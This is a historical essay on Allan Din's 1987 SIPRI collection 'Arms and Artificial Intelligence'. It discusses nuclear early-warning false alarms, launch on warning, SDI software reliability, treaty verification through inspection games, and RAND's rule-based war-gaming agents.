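# Allan M. Din's 1987 SIPRI volume on artificial intelligence, nuclear command and early warning

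## The book, its authors and the warning systems of 1987

*Arms and Artificial Intelligence* (1987) is a collection of essays on how advanced computing might affect weapons and arms control. Allan M. Din edited the 229-page book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Oxford University Press published it in SIPRI's monograph series. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads on missiles that could reach the other in half an hour. Computers already linked the sensors that would detect an attack to the people who would have to respond. The book also covers battlefield automation, treaty verification and the modelling of strategy. SIPRI presented it as the first attempt at a broad overview of information technology, particularly machine intelligence, in the context of international security.

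The institute was founded in 1966 to commemorate Sweden's 150 years of unbroken peace, according to the front pages of its yearbook (SIPRI, 1987). The Swedish Parliament paid most of its costs. Its governing board had members from both West and East Germany, and the book also drew on both sides of the Cold War. Din and his thirteen contributors came from six countries, and three of them, Gennady Kochetkov, Vladimir Averchev and Viktor Sergeev, wrote from the Soviet Union.

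Din, born in 1945, seems to have come to computers through work on space weapons. The bibliography at PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, lists a 1983 article by Din on stopping the arms race in outer space and a 1987 article on nuclear test bans. Din was also one of two people from SIPRI who worked on *Nuclear weapons* (1986), the survey of the world's nuclear forces that Arkin, Burrows and colleagues prepared for the SIPRI yearbook. SIPRI's *Arms and Disarmament* (1986) included a short chapter by Din, "Strategic Computing: New Risks and Vulnerabilities", in its part on outer space. The book covered nuclear command, control and communications (C3, or NC3 for nuclear forces) under a separate heading, in a chapter by William Arkin and Richard Fieldhouse. The term refers to the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces.

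### The twelve chapters

Din opens the 1987 book with an overview of the prospects for AI in weapons and arms control. In the second part, which covers the technology, Robert Dale introduces artificial intelligence, Lennart Fahlén describes the hardware it needs, and Alex Andrew compares human and machine intelligence in the context of conflict.

The third part covers military and strategic implications. Ingvar Åkersten writes about the Strategic Computing Programme, a Pentagon research effort, and Randolph Nikutta writes about the automated tactical battlefield. Herbert Lin discusses software and systems issues in missile defence. The three Soviet authors write about AI and disarmament.

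The last part is about arms control. Torleiv Orhaug covers the use of computers to monitor states and verify that they keep their agreements. Paul Davis writes on simulation as a way to study nuclear strategy, and Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour apply game theory to verification and stability. Din ends the part with ARMCO-1, a program meant to help with nuclear arms control.

No chapter title mentions nuclear command or early warning, the detection of a missile attack by satellite and radar before the warheads arrive, so readers interested in those subjects have to look in chapters nominally about something else. Din's overview is the obvious place to start. Andrew's comparison of people and machines in conflict bears on who should judge a warning, and the missile defence Lin discusses would have to act on the same kind of warning within minutes. The Soviet chapter and Davis's chapter on nuclear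 strategy are also relevant. The other seven chapters matter less here, though Orhaug's chapter and Din's last one are among the more hopeful in the book.

### From satellite to order

The general steps from a warning to a decision were fairly well known by 1987. The computer scientist Alan Borning used open sources to describe the American sequence in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

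Satellites would detect an attack first. Their infrared sensors could pick up the heat of a burning missile engine seconds after launch, and computers turned the raw data into usable results within minutes. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain came next, and could detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) within about 15 minutes of launch, roughly halfway through its flight. American procedure called for an independent system to confirm an attack. Radar worked on a different physical principle, so a fault that caused a false alarm in an infrared satellite was very unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

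The reports went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), whose command post lay 1,200 feet under the granite of Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. A communications computer there sent the processed results to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, Canadian headquarters in Ottawa, and the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled bombers and land-based missiles.

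Officers then had to decide whether to believe what they saw. They could telephone one another, compare displays and ask whether the reported launches made sense as an attack. The formal procedure had three levels. The first, a Missile Display Conference, was fairly routine. The second, a Threat Assessment Conference, was more serious and brought together the senior duty officers. The third, a Missile Attack Conference, brought in the president and all the other senior people, and as far as Borning could establish, nobody had ever called one. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 stopped at the second level.

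Some forces began to move before the question reached the president. Bomber crews could start their engines to avoid being caught on the ground, and airborne command posts could take off. Those steps were reversible, unlike the president's order to launch, which had to travel back down through the command system to the missile crews.

NORAD's five largest on-line computers were Honeywell 6080s, from a series designed in the mid-1960s mainly for batch work, in which a machine runs jobs one after another instead of responding to events as they happen. A 1982 congressional report called the NORAD machines "dangerously obsolete", and the Air Force planned to replace the Honeywells with IBM computers in 1988.

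The Soviet Union had a comparable system under its Air Defence Forces, with satellites, early-warning radars and an underground command centre reportedly about 50 kilometres from Moscow. Much less was publicly known about how Soviet officers handled a warning or how often their system had gone wrong.

### How many minutes

An ICBM took about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and other attacks could leave less time. If leaders waited for radar to confirm what the satellites had detected, perhaps 15 minutes were left for the officers' assessment, the conference, the president's decision, the transmission of the order and the launch.

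Missiles from submarines off an enemy's coast arrived sooner, especially if the submarine was close. American submarines in the Arctic Ocean had been able to strike the Soviet Union since the 1960s, but Borning pointed out that the combination of short flight and great accuracy was new in the 1980s. The American Pershing II, based in West Germany, would reach Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less, which was less time than an American officer might wait for radar to pick up an ICBM. Arkin and colleagues counted 108 of them deployed by the end of 1985. Whether they could reach the command centres around Moscow was disputed. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, said that Moscow had responded by putting more nuclear-armed submarines off the American coasts, which left the United States less time as well.

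### Launch on warning and crisis stability

Short flight times would matter less if leaders could afford to wait. Launch on warning is the policy of not waiting: a country fires its own missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate once there is no doubt that it happened. ("Launch under attack" is a slippery neighbour. Some writers of the time used it as a synonym, others for a policy that demands stronger confirmation.)

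The case for launch on warning rested on missile accuracy. A missile in a silo cannot move, and its enemy knows where it is. Half the warheads from the older American Titan II were expected to land within about 1,300 metres of their targets, compared with 280 metres for the Minuteman III and reportedly 30 for the Pershing II. Even a heavily reinforced silo might not survive weapons that accurate, so a country that feared losing its silo-based missiles could plan to launch them before the incoming warheads hit. Submarines at sea were not vulnerable in this way. But American doctrine called for land-based missiles, submarines and bombers each to be able to retaliate, and the Soviet Union kept a larger share of its warheads on land than the United States did.

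Neither government would say plainly that launch on warning was its policy. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, denied it outright in March 1983. That May the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, John Vessey, told senators that new MX missiles in old silos would be vulnerable only "if we ride out the attack", but declined to say whether the country was moving away from doing so. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command testified that launch on warning was an option the United States had to keep. Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, went further, testifying that American forces were in practice already set up for it. Blair's testimony is the most worrying of these because it concerns what the forces were ready to do, and public statements of doctrine are easy to make.

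The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a detailed version of the policy, for use if American submarines ever became vulnerable. His system would fire about 50 Minuteman missiles on the evidence of infrared satellites. The response would be fixed in advance, and leaders would only have to judge whether a massive attack was under way. Garwin intended the missiles to fly unarmed until they received a coded command. Borning objected that the system gave up the check from a second kind of sensor, and that Soviet radars would detect the 50 missiles whether or not they were armed.

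Strategists use the term crisis stability for a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war. Accurate missiles aimed at fixed silos weaken it, because whoever fires first may destroy the other side's unused weapons. Launch on warning partly restores it, because an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack. But the policy works only if the warning is true, and Borning expected that any country adopting it would switch it on only in a crisis, when officers would be least inclined to dismiss an alarm as a computer error.

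### What "artificial intelligence" meant

The AI of 1987 had little in common with the systems now called AI. Its most prominent form was the expert system, a program that draws conclusions from if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge. A hypothetical rule for a warning centre might be "if radar reports missiles and no satellite detected a launch, then treat the report as doubtful." A working program held hundreds or thousands of such rules and chained them together.

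*Computing, research, and war*, an article in the *Communications of the ACM*, traces most of the support for American AI research since the late 1950s to the military research establishment, and dates the push towards specific military products to the 1980s. The founding document of that push was *Strategic Computing* (1983), in which the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked for about $600 million over five years to build "machine intelligence technology".

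DARPA argued for expert systems with a story about a radar that was supposed to track aircraft automatically, whatever they did. The other side, which owned the same model, sent its aircraft over the horizon in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all of them, and a crash programme took several days to rewrite the software. Expert systems were meant to be less rigid, because people could quickly change the rules and see the reasoning behind the program's conclusions. That would have shortened the repair, but it would not have helped on the first day, since somebody still had to think of the trick before writing a rule for it.

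The programme had three demonstration projects: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for an aircraft carrier group. The third comes closest to nuclear command. It was to assemble a picture of the battle from all available data, rank hypotheses about what the enemy intended, propose courses of action and simulate how each might turn out. After the commander chose one, the system would write and send out the plan, then monitor it for signs of failure.

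DARPA estimated that this would take some 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second. Expert systems then averaged about 2,000 rules, and the most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second, at most 1/250 of the speed needed. DARPA added that the same technology would support missile defence, where events would move so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely.

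In the 1983 plan, written before anybody had built either system, the Navy's commander kept the decision, but the missile-defence commander probably would not.

In "Computer technology", a 2003 review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of a history of the programme, John Alic described a billion-dollar effort whose goals changed repeatedly and which became part of a wider scheme for supercomputers and networks after about 1990. Alic thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, but found that it had produced few civilian products.

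The missile defence that DARPA had in mind was also the aim of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan announced in 1983 and which was to be partly based in space. The administration suggested that such defences could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics doubted that anyone could write such complex software, or trust it without testing it in a war. The programme also stood in the way of arms control. Arkin and colleagues recorded that both sides at the Geneva talks offered to halve their strategic nuclear forces, but Washington demanded the right to pursue SDI and Moscow demanded an end to it.

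### Reception

The book drew modest attention at first. The journal *Millennium* devoted three pages to it in a *Book Review* (1989). Richard Ennals (1989) mentioned it in passing in *Artificial intelligence*, a review of Blay Whitby's handbook on professionalism in AI. He contrasted his own book on SDI, which he called "polemical and partisan", with Din's collection, which "focused on technical issues".

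The book's reputation grew once armies began to buy AI in earnest. Researchers who compiled a collection on AI and arms control in 2022 opened with Din's book and called it "seminal". They took from it the idea that military AI is a double-edged sword, which could lead to failures of control and accidental war but could also provide better tools for arms control.

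## The case that automation makes accidental nuclear war more likely

Later readers took two dangers from Din's book, failures of control and accidental war, and in a nuclear command system the first can cause the second. A computer that wrongly reports a missile attack could start a war that neither government wants, because people have only minutes to find the mistake. Din also wrote a paper on advanced computing for another 1987 collection, and SIPRI's *The Uncertain Course* (1987) concluded that the risk of inadvertent war was growing while the risk of deliberate war shrank.

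People could make this case while still expecting humans to control the decision to launch. In *‘Launch On Warning’*, an article for the activist magazine *Science for the People*, Schaefer (1981) reported that the disarmament researcher Randall Forsberg thought nobody would ever adopt fully automatic launch on warning, but expected the procedures for judging a warning and responding to it to interlock ever more smoothly. A president would still give the order, but the worry was how much the president and the officers advising the president could still judge for themselves.

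### The tape and the chip

Alex Andrew's chapter compared human and machine intelligence in the context of conflict. Two American false alarms had already provided some evidence on this.

On 9 November 1979 someone loaded a test tape of a simulated attack into a NORAD computer that was, by mistake, feeding the live warning system. The alert lasted six minutes. Ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada, and air traffic control centres across the country were told to prepare to clear the skies. According to Schaefer, all the ICBM bases went on low-level alert, in which crews took their launch keys and verification codes out of strongboxes and put the keys in their slots. To launch, they still needed a valid coded order and two pairs of people to turn the keys within seconds of each other.

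A broken part caused the second alarm. At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed ICBMs, and then a display at the Pentagon showed submarine missiles. By then about 100 B-52 crews had orders to start their engines, land-based missile crews were on higher alert, and the airborne command post for the Pacific had taken off from Hawaii. The senior duty officers conferred and cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

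NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would recur, and three days later it did. Engineers traced it to a single chip in the computer that passed NORAD's results to the other command posts. That computer constantly sent filler messages to test its lines. They had the same form as a real attack message, but with a zero for the number of missiles detected. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zero. As Borning noted, the messages carried none of the standard checks that would have exposed the corruption.

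The officers could doubt the alarm without knowing any of this, because the launches followed no logical pattern, the command posts were receiving different information, and NORAD itself had no sign of an attack. The communications computer was sending correctly formed messages and had no way to judge, as an officer could, whether a real enemy would attack like that. Borning thought that computers in general, including the AI of the time, lacked common sense and typically gave no sign when a situation was beyond what they could handle.

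There was also pressure to automate the work of comparing and combining warning reports, which people had done well. One defence-industry manager whom Borning quoted wanted "fully automated methods" for merging reports from many sources into a single picture, because there was too much data to combine by hand. But in June 1980 the disagreement between displays revealed the error, and a system that merged the reports into one picture could have hidden it.

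According to Schaefer, alarms serious enough to bring the senior duty officers into conference occurred once every few years before 1979, then four times between October 1979 and June 1980. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee. NORAD made changes, some already under way: a separate site for running tests, a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, and a routine for detecting corrupted messages. These repairs dealt with problems involving a tape and a chip, but a different fault could cause another false alert. The senators still expected more false alerts, and wrote that "we must rely on the collective judgment of the people manning the system".

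### Ninety seconds

Lin's chapter dealt with software and systems in missile defence, where people would have even less time to use their judgement. Lin's earlier paper, *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985), replaced a draft that had circulated as "Military software and BMD: an insoluble problem?" That December, Lin told a wider public in Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible. Borning, who thanked Lin for advice on arms control, reached a similar conclusion in 1987 and set out the reasoning step by step.

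*Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Gozzo, 1985), a US Air Force master's thesis, describes what the SDI software had to do. The software would filter raw data from sensors, then assign sensors and weapons to targets, choosing the course of action that would, say, destroy the most missiles. It would then report to authorities outside the system, who had to work out what the enemy was doing and set a level of alert. SDI planned to begin hitting missiles while their engines were still burning, which meant acting within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch. Official estimates of the software's length ran from six to ten million lines.

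Before anyone can write such a program, someone has to specify what it should do in every circumstance it might meet. Borning considered this the hardest problem, and gave the example of 5 October 1960, when the warning system at NORAD indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. The radar at Thule in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should behave.

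Better programming does not solve this. In some cases a mathematician can prove that a program does what its specification requires, but such a proof in 1960 would have shown the moon alarm to be correct behaviour. Automatic programming, in which a computer writes the program from the specification, has the same limitation. The people Gozzo interviewed, who all worked for the Defense Department, listed it among the most promising uses of AI in missile defence, along with expert systems and programs that handle ordinary language. Gozzo warned that the results were opinions, not established facts.

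Engineers usually find the holes in a specification by running a system in real use and fixing what goes wrong. Routine operation soon exposes an error like the false alarm caused by the moon, but for a missile defence, real use would mean a nuclear war. Simulations help, but their designers can only include what they have thought of. Repairs are also risky, and Borning cited an estimate that 20 to 50% of them introduce a new error. On the first space shuttle, a patch for a timing fault created a 1 in 67 chance that the main computers would not synchronise when switched on. The new fault arose from the redundancy meant to make the shuttle safe, and it delayed the launch at the last minute. SDI's programmers would have had to keep patching for as long as Soviet engineers kept changing their missiles, and some of the computers would have been in orbit.

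In the first 90 seconds, people would have very little left to decide, and a national leader almost certainly nothing. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the SDI programme, suggested keeping important parts of the system off automatic control except in a crisis. That would have made accidents in peacetime less likely, but it would also have meant switching on an untested machine during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

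Borning thought a defence that fired at nothing could still be dangerous, though less so than a missile launched by accident. Some of the proposed defensive weapons were nuclear, and a Soviet officer might not be able to tell quickly enough whether a missile rising from a submarine was an interceptor or an offensive weapon. The defence would also be connected to the rest of the American strategic forces, so a false activation could set off further alerts on both sides.

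In defense of SDI, a Pentagon study group proposed splitting the system into loosely connected battle stations, so that no single program had to run everything. Borning replied that each station would then have to do everything the whole system did, and that the stations would still affect one another, if only through the noise from exploding warheads. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI*, a study for Congress, largely supported the critics. It found a significant probability of a catastrophic software failure, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*. The Heritage paper itself rejected the critics' view that a working system was infeasible.

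The argument from testing is strong, but it supports a narrower conclusion than some critics drew. It shows that nobody could have had good grounds for trusting the system, but not that the system would have failed. A Soviet planner could not have been sure that it would fail either. As Jacky observes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, the United States never built it, so the question stayed open.

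### Two nervous command systems

Both countries already had the missiles and sensors to launch on warning without SDI. Supporters of the policy knew about the risk of error and thought it manageable. Schaefer reported that Garwin, the physicist who wanted to fire 50 missiles on satellite evidence, even considered the policy morally superior, because the United States would not aim its land-based missiles at Soviet ones and so would have no means of striking first. Garwin also calculated the chance that random electrical noise would imitate a launch code. He found that even if 1,000 stray signals arrived every minute, accidental firings would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

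Borning did not dispute the arithmetic, but it covered only one way for things to go wrong. A genuine code sent by a president who had received a false warning would pass every cryptographic test. William Perry, until recently the Pentagon's head of research and a strong believer in military electronics, said that launch on warning "amounts to turning over the decision to start World War III". At least one citizen sued, arguing that the Pentagon already operated a launch-on-warning capability, and that this unlawfully took the power to declare war from Congress and passed the president's powers to subordinates.

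Soviet writers made a related case. Din's book had a Soviet chapter on AI and disarmament, and in December 1987 a Moscow journal of world affairs carried two articles on similar themes, which an American government translation service published in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988). In the first, Lev Tolkunov argued that when decisions must be made in minutes or seconds, people turn to computers for help, and so "transfer intelligent political decisions to the trust of robots", which cannot be perfectly reliable. Tolkunov's remedy was to get rid of nuclear weapons. Most of the article is a polemic against American strategy, and it offers little detail about how a computer error would lead to war.

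The second article, by Alexei Arbatov and Alexander Savelyev, is much better. It is about the command system, parts of which had become easier to destroy than many of the weapons. American studies found that even NORAD's headquarters, deep inside a mountain, had little chance of surviving a direct hit. An attacker might therefore do better to cut the links between leaders and weapons than to target missiles, and a leader who feared this would worry about being unable to send an order to retaliate.

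Arbatov and Savelyev thought the two obvious ways to ease that fear were both dangerous. Leaders can plan to launch on warning, while the links still work, or they can authorise lower-level commanders to fire without an order from above. Either step improves positive control, the assurance that weapons will fire when leaders order it. But leaders also need negative control, the assurance that nothing fires without an order. Delegation weakens this directly, and launch on warning leaves so little time for checking that the order itself may be a mistake.

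In a crisis, two governments can each act defensively at every step and still both end up closer to firing, which Arbatov and Savelyev called a strategic "resonance". Suppose Washington sends its bombers and airborne command posts into the air as a precaution. Moscow can't tell whether the aircraft are moving to safety or preparing to attack, so it brings its own forces closer to launch. American satellites and listening posts detect this, giving Washington more reason to be afraid than it had before.

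Borning, working from American sources, had come to much the same view that the two countries' forces were in effect a single interacting system, which became more tightly coupled as tension rose. The precedent was 1914, when mobilisation by one European power led others to mobilise. After the June 1980 alarm, the Pentagon said that it had seen no rise in Soviet readiness. But Thomas Ross, an assistant secretary of defense, answered "I'm going to duck that question" when reporters asked him about the danger of escalating responses.

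Nobody could say how the two systems would behave together under stress. The United States had raised the readiness of its strategic forces several times since 1945, but the Soviet Union never had, according to the Western studies that Arbatov and Savelyev cited, so the two had never been on high alert at the same time. Nobody could responsibly run a realistic test of how they would interact, and the same was true of missile defence.

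The Soviet evidence is one-sided. Soviet authors could discuss American failures at length, but neither article mentions a Soviet one, although Stanislav Petrov had dealt with a serious false alarm near Moscow in 1983. Borning had looked for Soviet incidents and found none on the public record. Still, much of Arbatov and Savelyev's argument applies to both countries. They wanted each side to give up launch on warning and the advance delegation of launch authority, and to build a simpler command system that could survive a surprise attack for a few hours, long enough to check what had happened, decide, and send one order. Bruce Blair, the former launch control officer, had suggested going further and withholding any authority to retaliate for 24 hours after an attack. Both proposals would rely more on bunkers and radio links and less on fast computers.

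### Why a crisis makes an alarm believable

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would mean an attack, so an officer who treated every alarm as a mistake would nearly always be right.

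If the chance of attack that day were 1 in 100, the same equipment would detect 990 of the 1,000 attacks expected in 100,000 such days. It would also produce 99 false alarms on the other 99,000 days. An alarm would then mean an attack about 91% of the time.

The machine is no more reliable than before, and a false alarm is just as likely on any day without an attack. The difference is that an attack already seemed more likely before the second alarm went off. An officer who takes that alarm more seriously is reasoning correctly, which makes the problem hard to fix through training. But the figure of 1 in 100 is an estimate by frightened people with poor information, not a measurement. If they are wrong, and the real chance is still 1 in 100,000, they will be 91% sure of an alarm that is false 99 times out of 100.

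A similar case, which Borning took from the strategist Paul Bracken, occurred on the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that this might trigger NATO's war plan, which at the time called for a single massive nuclear attack. The jets were in fact a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had come down with mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. Without the crises, the four reports probably would not have seemed connected.

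### The reply of the time

Defenders of the existing arrangements could point out that people had caught every one of these errors. Borning agreed with most reviewers that the United States had come nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. The procedures included human judgement and left time for it. As a further safeguard, a second kind of sensor had to confirm an attack.

With the same invented numbers, if a second sensor that is independent of the first and just as accurate detects nothing on the crisis day, the chance that the first alarm is real drops from 91% to about 9%. Garwin's scheme would have lacked this protection against false alarms.

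This reply is good but limited. It explains why Borning did not rank an isolated computer error among the main risks of war. But the two famous faults, in the tape and the chip, corrupted the system at a point past the sensors, where the data had already reached the computers, and a tape that simulates an attack can simulate both satellite and radar reports. Engineers have also been wrong before about whether systems would fail independently. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a fire in one cable tray disabled many backup safety systems.

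People can also make bad decisions, even when they have time. Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a civilian airliner, more than two hours after it entered Soviet airspace. But without time, nobody can check whether a warning is real. The officers on duty on 3 June 1980 took more than three minutes to dismiss their alarm, over twice as long as the SDI plan allowed for its first shots.

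## The case that computers can help to prevent war

The hopeful side of Din's book is about using computers to check whether states have kept treaties and to study how a nuclear war might start. People doing this work have time to catch a computer's mistakes before anyone acts on them. Inspectors may have months, and analysts can rerun a simulation as often as they like, while officers judging a missile warning have minutes.

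### Watching a treaty partner

Torleiv Orhaug's subject is monitoring and verification. Monitoring means collecting evidence of what another state is doing, for instance with satellites or with seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping its word. Computers can help with both because there is a lot of evidence and most of it is uninteresting. A satellite may photograph the same missile field hundreds of times before anything changes, and a seismic network records many earthquakes for every explosion. A program that picks out the few images or signals worth a closer look gives analysts more time to study them. If the program makes a mistake, analysts usually waste some hours or miss a clue that the next photograph may supply.

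But better analysis does not settle the political argument. SIPRI pointed out in the introduction to an earlier book on verification that most people would never be able to judge most monitoring technologies for themselves, even with full information. If the analysis is automated, outsiders have to take that on trust too.

Machine learning has since made this kind of help much more powerful. An expert system could recognise only what its programmers had written rules for. *Machine Learning-Powered Artificial Intelligence in Arms Control* (Lueck 2019) describes how a newer program learns to read an image from labelled examples. One layer of calculations compares the brightness of pixels to find edges, the next combines edges into corners and outlines, and a third combines those into parts of objects. Lueck found that such programs improve the recognition of objects and changes in satellite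 images, and of events in seismic and acoustic data.

The programs produce probabilities, and people have to decide how high a probability is enough to act on. This is awkward for a treaty because a government accused of hiding a missile launcher will want to know why, and Lueck notes that the most accurate programs tend to be the hardest to explain. Deliberately misleading data can also cause errors, and the state under inspection has a motive to mislead and some control over what the satellite records.

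### When the risk of detection deters

Verification does the most good if the risk of detection stops governments from cheating. Brams and Kilgour studied this deterrent effect using game theory, which analyzes choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Inspection games in arms control*, a survey that Kilgour co-wrote, traces this approach to about 1961, when researchers began to model the inspection of a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, defines the basic situation. An inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as surely and as early as possible. The other party may gain from a violation but faces punishment if the inspector finds it.

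A simplified example, not taken from Brams and Kilgour, shows how the calculation works. Suppose a state gains 1 by cheating undetected, loses 4 if the inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it complies. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings an average of 1 × (1 − p) − 4 × p, or 1 − 5p, which is positive only when p is below 20%. An inspector who catches one violation in four could therefore deter this state, so a treaty can work even when monitoring is far from perfect.

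The threshold depends on the penalty as much as on the satellites. If a detected cheat lost only 1, because its treaty partners did no more than protest, the threshold would rise to 50%. False accusations also raise it. If the inspector wrongly accuses a law-abiding state 10% of the time, and each accusation brings the same loss of 4, then compliance brings an average loss of 0.4. The chance of detecting a real violation must then exceed 28% for compliance to be the better choice.

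Some states might not respond to such incentives at all. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, divided treaty partners into "violators", who cheat whatever the risk, "compliers", who keep the treaty without any inspection, and "deterrables", the only group whose behaviour inspection changes. Weissenberger worked out how strong the evidence should be before a government treats it as a violation, and when a government does best not to verify at all. Not verifying can be best when the partner is almost certainly a complier, because verification would find few violations and might lead to some false accusations.

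Inspectors also have a limited number of visits. Kilgour's later paper *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* modelled a single production site and an inspector with a few short-notice visits to use before the treaty expires. The other side decides over time how much to cheat. More cheating brings a bigger gain but makes a visit more likely to expose it.

The connection with war is indirect. A government that cannot tell how many missiles its rival has may assume the worst and build more of its own, or fear a surprise attack. A treaty that both sides can check gives them less reason for either.

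### ARMCO-1

In its summary of the book, SIPRI calls ARMCO-1, Din's arms control program, an expert system but does not describe its rules or results. An expert system for this purpose would generally need facts about each side's weapons and rules for judging them. One rule might be "if a missile carries several warheads and sits in a fixed silo, then treat it as a tempting target." With enough such rules, a program could list the weapons that a draft treaty would make more or less tempting to attack. Negotiators could then look up and debate the rule behind each item. ARMCO-1 may have worked quite differently.

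A medical expert system can draw on doctors who have seen thousands of patients and know how most of them fared. Nobody has comparable experience of nuclear war, so it is hard to say who the experts are for any program of this kind. Paul Davis had the same problem on a much larger scale.

### Ivan and Sam

Davis directed the Strategy Assessment Center at RAND, an American research organisation that did much of its work for the Pentagon. His chapter is about a kind of simulation that RAND explained in detail in its reports from those years.

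The work grew out of dissatisfaction with traditional war games, in which teams of people played the United States and the Soviet Union while a control team decided how battles turned out and what other countries did. Davis (1984), in *RAND's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, complained that such games were slow, expensive and narrow. After a game, nobody knew what would have happened if someone else had played the president.

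RAND responded by replacing the players with programs. A Red Agent stood in for the Soviet leadership and a Blue Agent for the American one. A Scenario Agent determined what countries such as Britain and France would do, and a Force Agent calculated the results of the fighting. People could still take over any of these roles. According to *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983), this provided a new ability to analyse many complex scenarios.

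The first Red Agent, which RAND demonstrated in January 1981, described each situation by 15 features, such as the location and level of the conflict. Its programmers had prescribed actions for a fairly small number of situations. For any other situation, the program found the closest of these and took the action prescribed for it. It made plausible decisions quickly, but observers could not see any reasoning behind them.

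Later models used if-then rules. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes how to build one. Because nobody could be sure how Soviet or American leaders would behave, RAND planned several versions of each, which it called Ivans and Sams. The analyst began with a short essay on an Ivan's world view, strategy, values and temperament, then filled in a checklist on matters such as willingness to use nuclear weapons. Next, the analyst sketched rough decision trees for a few key situations, drew guiding principles from these, and wrote the rules. Under one simple rule, an Ivan would treat NATO mobilisation as a warning of conventional war in Europe.

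The model assessed the situation, adjusted its assumptions about the opponent, projected what might come next and chose a war plan. It could test the plan with a "look-ahead", a smaller simulation inside the main one. The look-ahead used the model's own assumptions about the world, which might be wrong because of poor intelligence, bias or a failure of command and control. An analyst could therefore study a war that neither side would have chosen if it had had accurate information.

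Suppose an Ivan has two rules, both invented for illustration. Under the first, waiting is very risky if the enemy is preparing to launch and Soviet command posts could not survive an attack. Under the second, Ivan strikes first if waiting is very risky and war looks certain. An analyst runs a crisis in which all of these conditions hold, and Ivan strikes. When the analyst reruns it with command posts that can survive, Ivan waits. Ivan also waits if the command posts are still vulnerable but war no longer looks certain. The analyst has separated the effect of vulnerable command posts from the effect of believing that war is certain, which nobody could do with a real crisis.

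### Why a leader might strike first

Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, applied this approach to how a leader might decide to start a nuclear war. Davis defined first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear attack on an opponent's homeland over some period, such as the next 100 years. It is broader than crisis stability because it depends on how often crises occur as well as on what happens in them. The study was a think piece about what a good simulation should contain, and its findings did not come from running one.

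Davis first wrote short stories that led plausibly to a first strike, drawing on history, fiction, war games and conversations with people who had planned or operated nuclear forces. Davis checked the stories against research on human reasoning, then arranged the paths to a strike in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how an accident could happen. Most of the paths involved desperation and fatalism rather than calculation.

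Three beliefs recurred in different forms: total war is inevitable and about to begin, the enemy will almost certainly strike if we do not, and striking second would be much worse than striking first. A leader can hold any of these beliefs when it is false. People under pressure ignore small probabilities, exaggerate the merits of the option they already prefer and see pure malice in their opponents. Once they expect war, they find it hard to take in a message that suggests otherwise. Davis saw some grounds for optimism, since political leaders are seldom overawed by military calculations, tend to seek a range of advice, and care enormously about avoiding the destruction of their country. But Davis doubted that these peacetime habits would always survive a nuclear crisis.

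Davis thought that analysts usually gave too much weight to the vulnerability of weapons and command systems, and too little to how frightened people would think about that vulnerability. Governments could still make forces and communications more likely to survive, and change doctrines that reward haste. Plans for prompt attacks on an enemy's weapons and leaders work better in a first strike, which gives a leader a reason to go first. Plans to launch under attack have a similar effect, because a leader who doubts there will be time may fire before the attack begins. Borning and the Soviet writers had a similar worry about launch on warning, but Davis came to it by asking how people reason rather than how computers fail.

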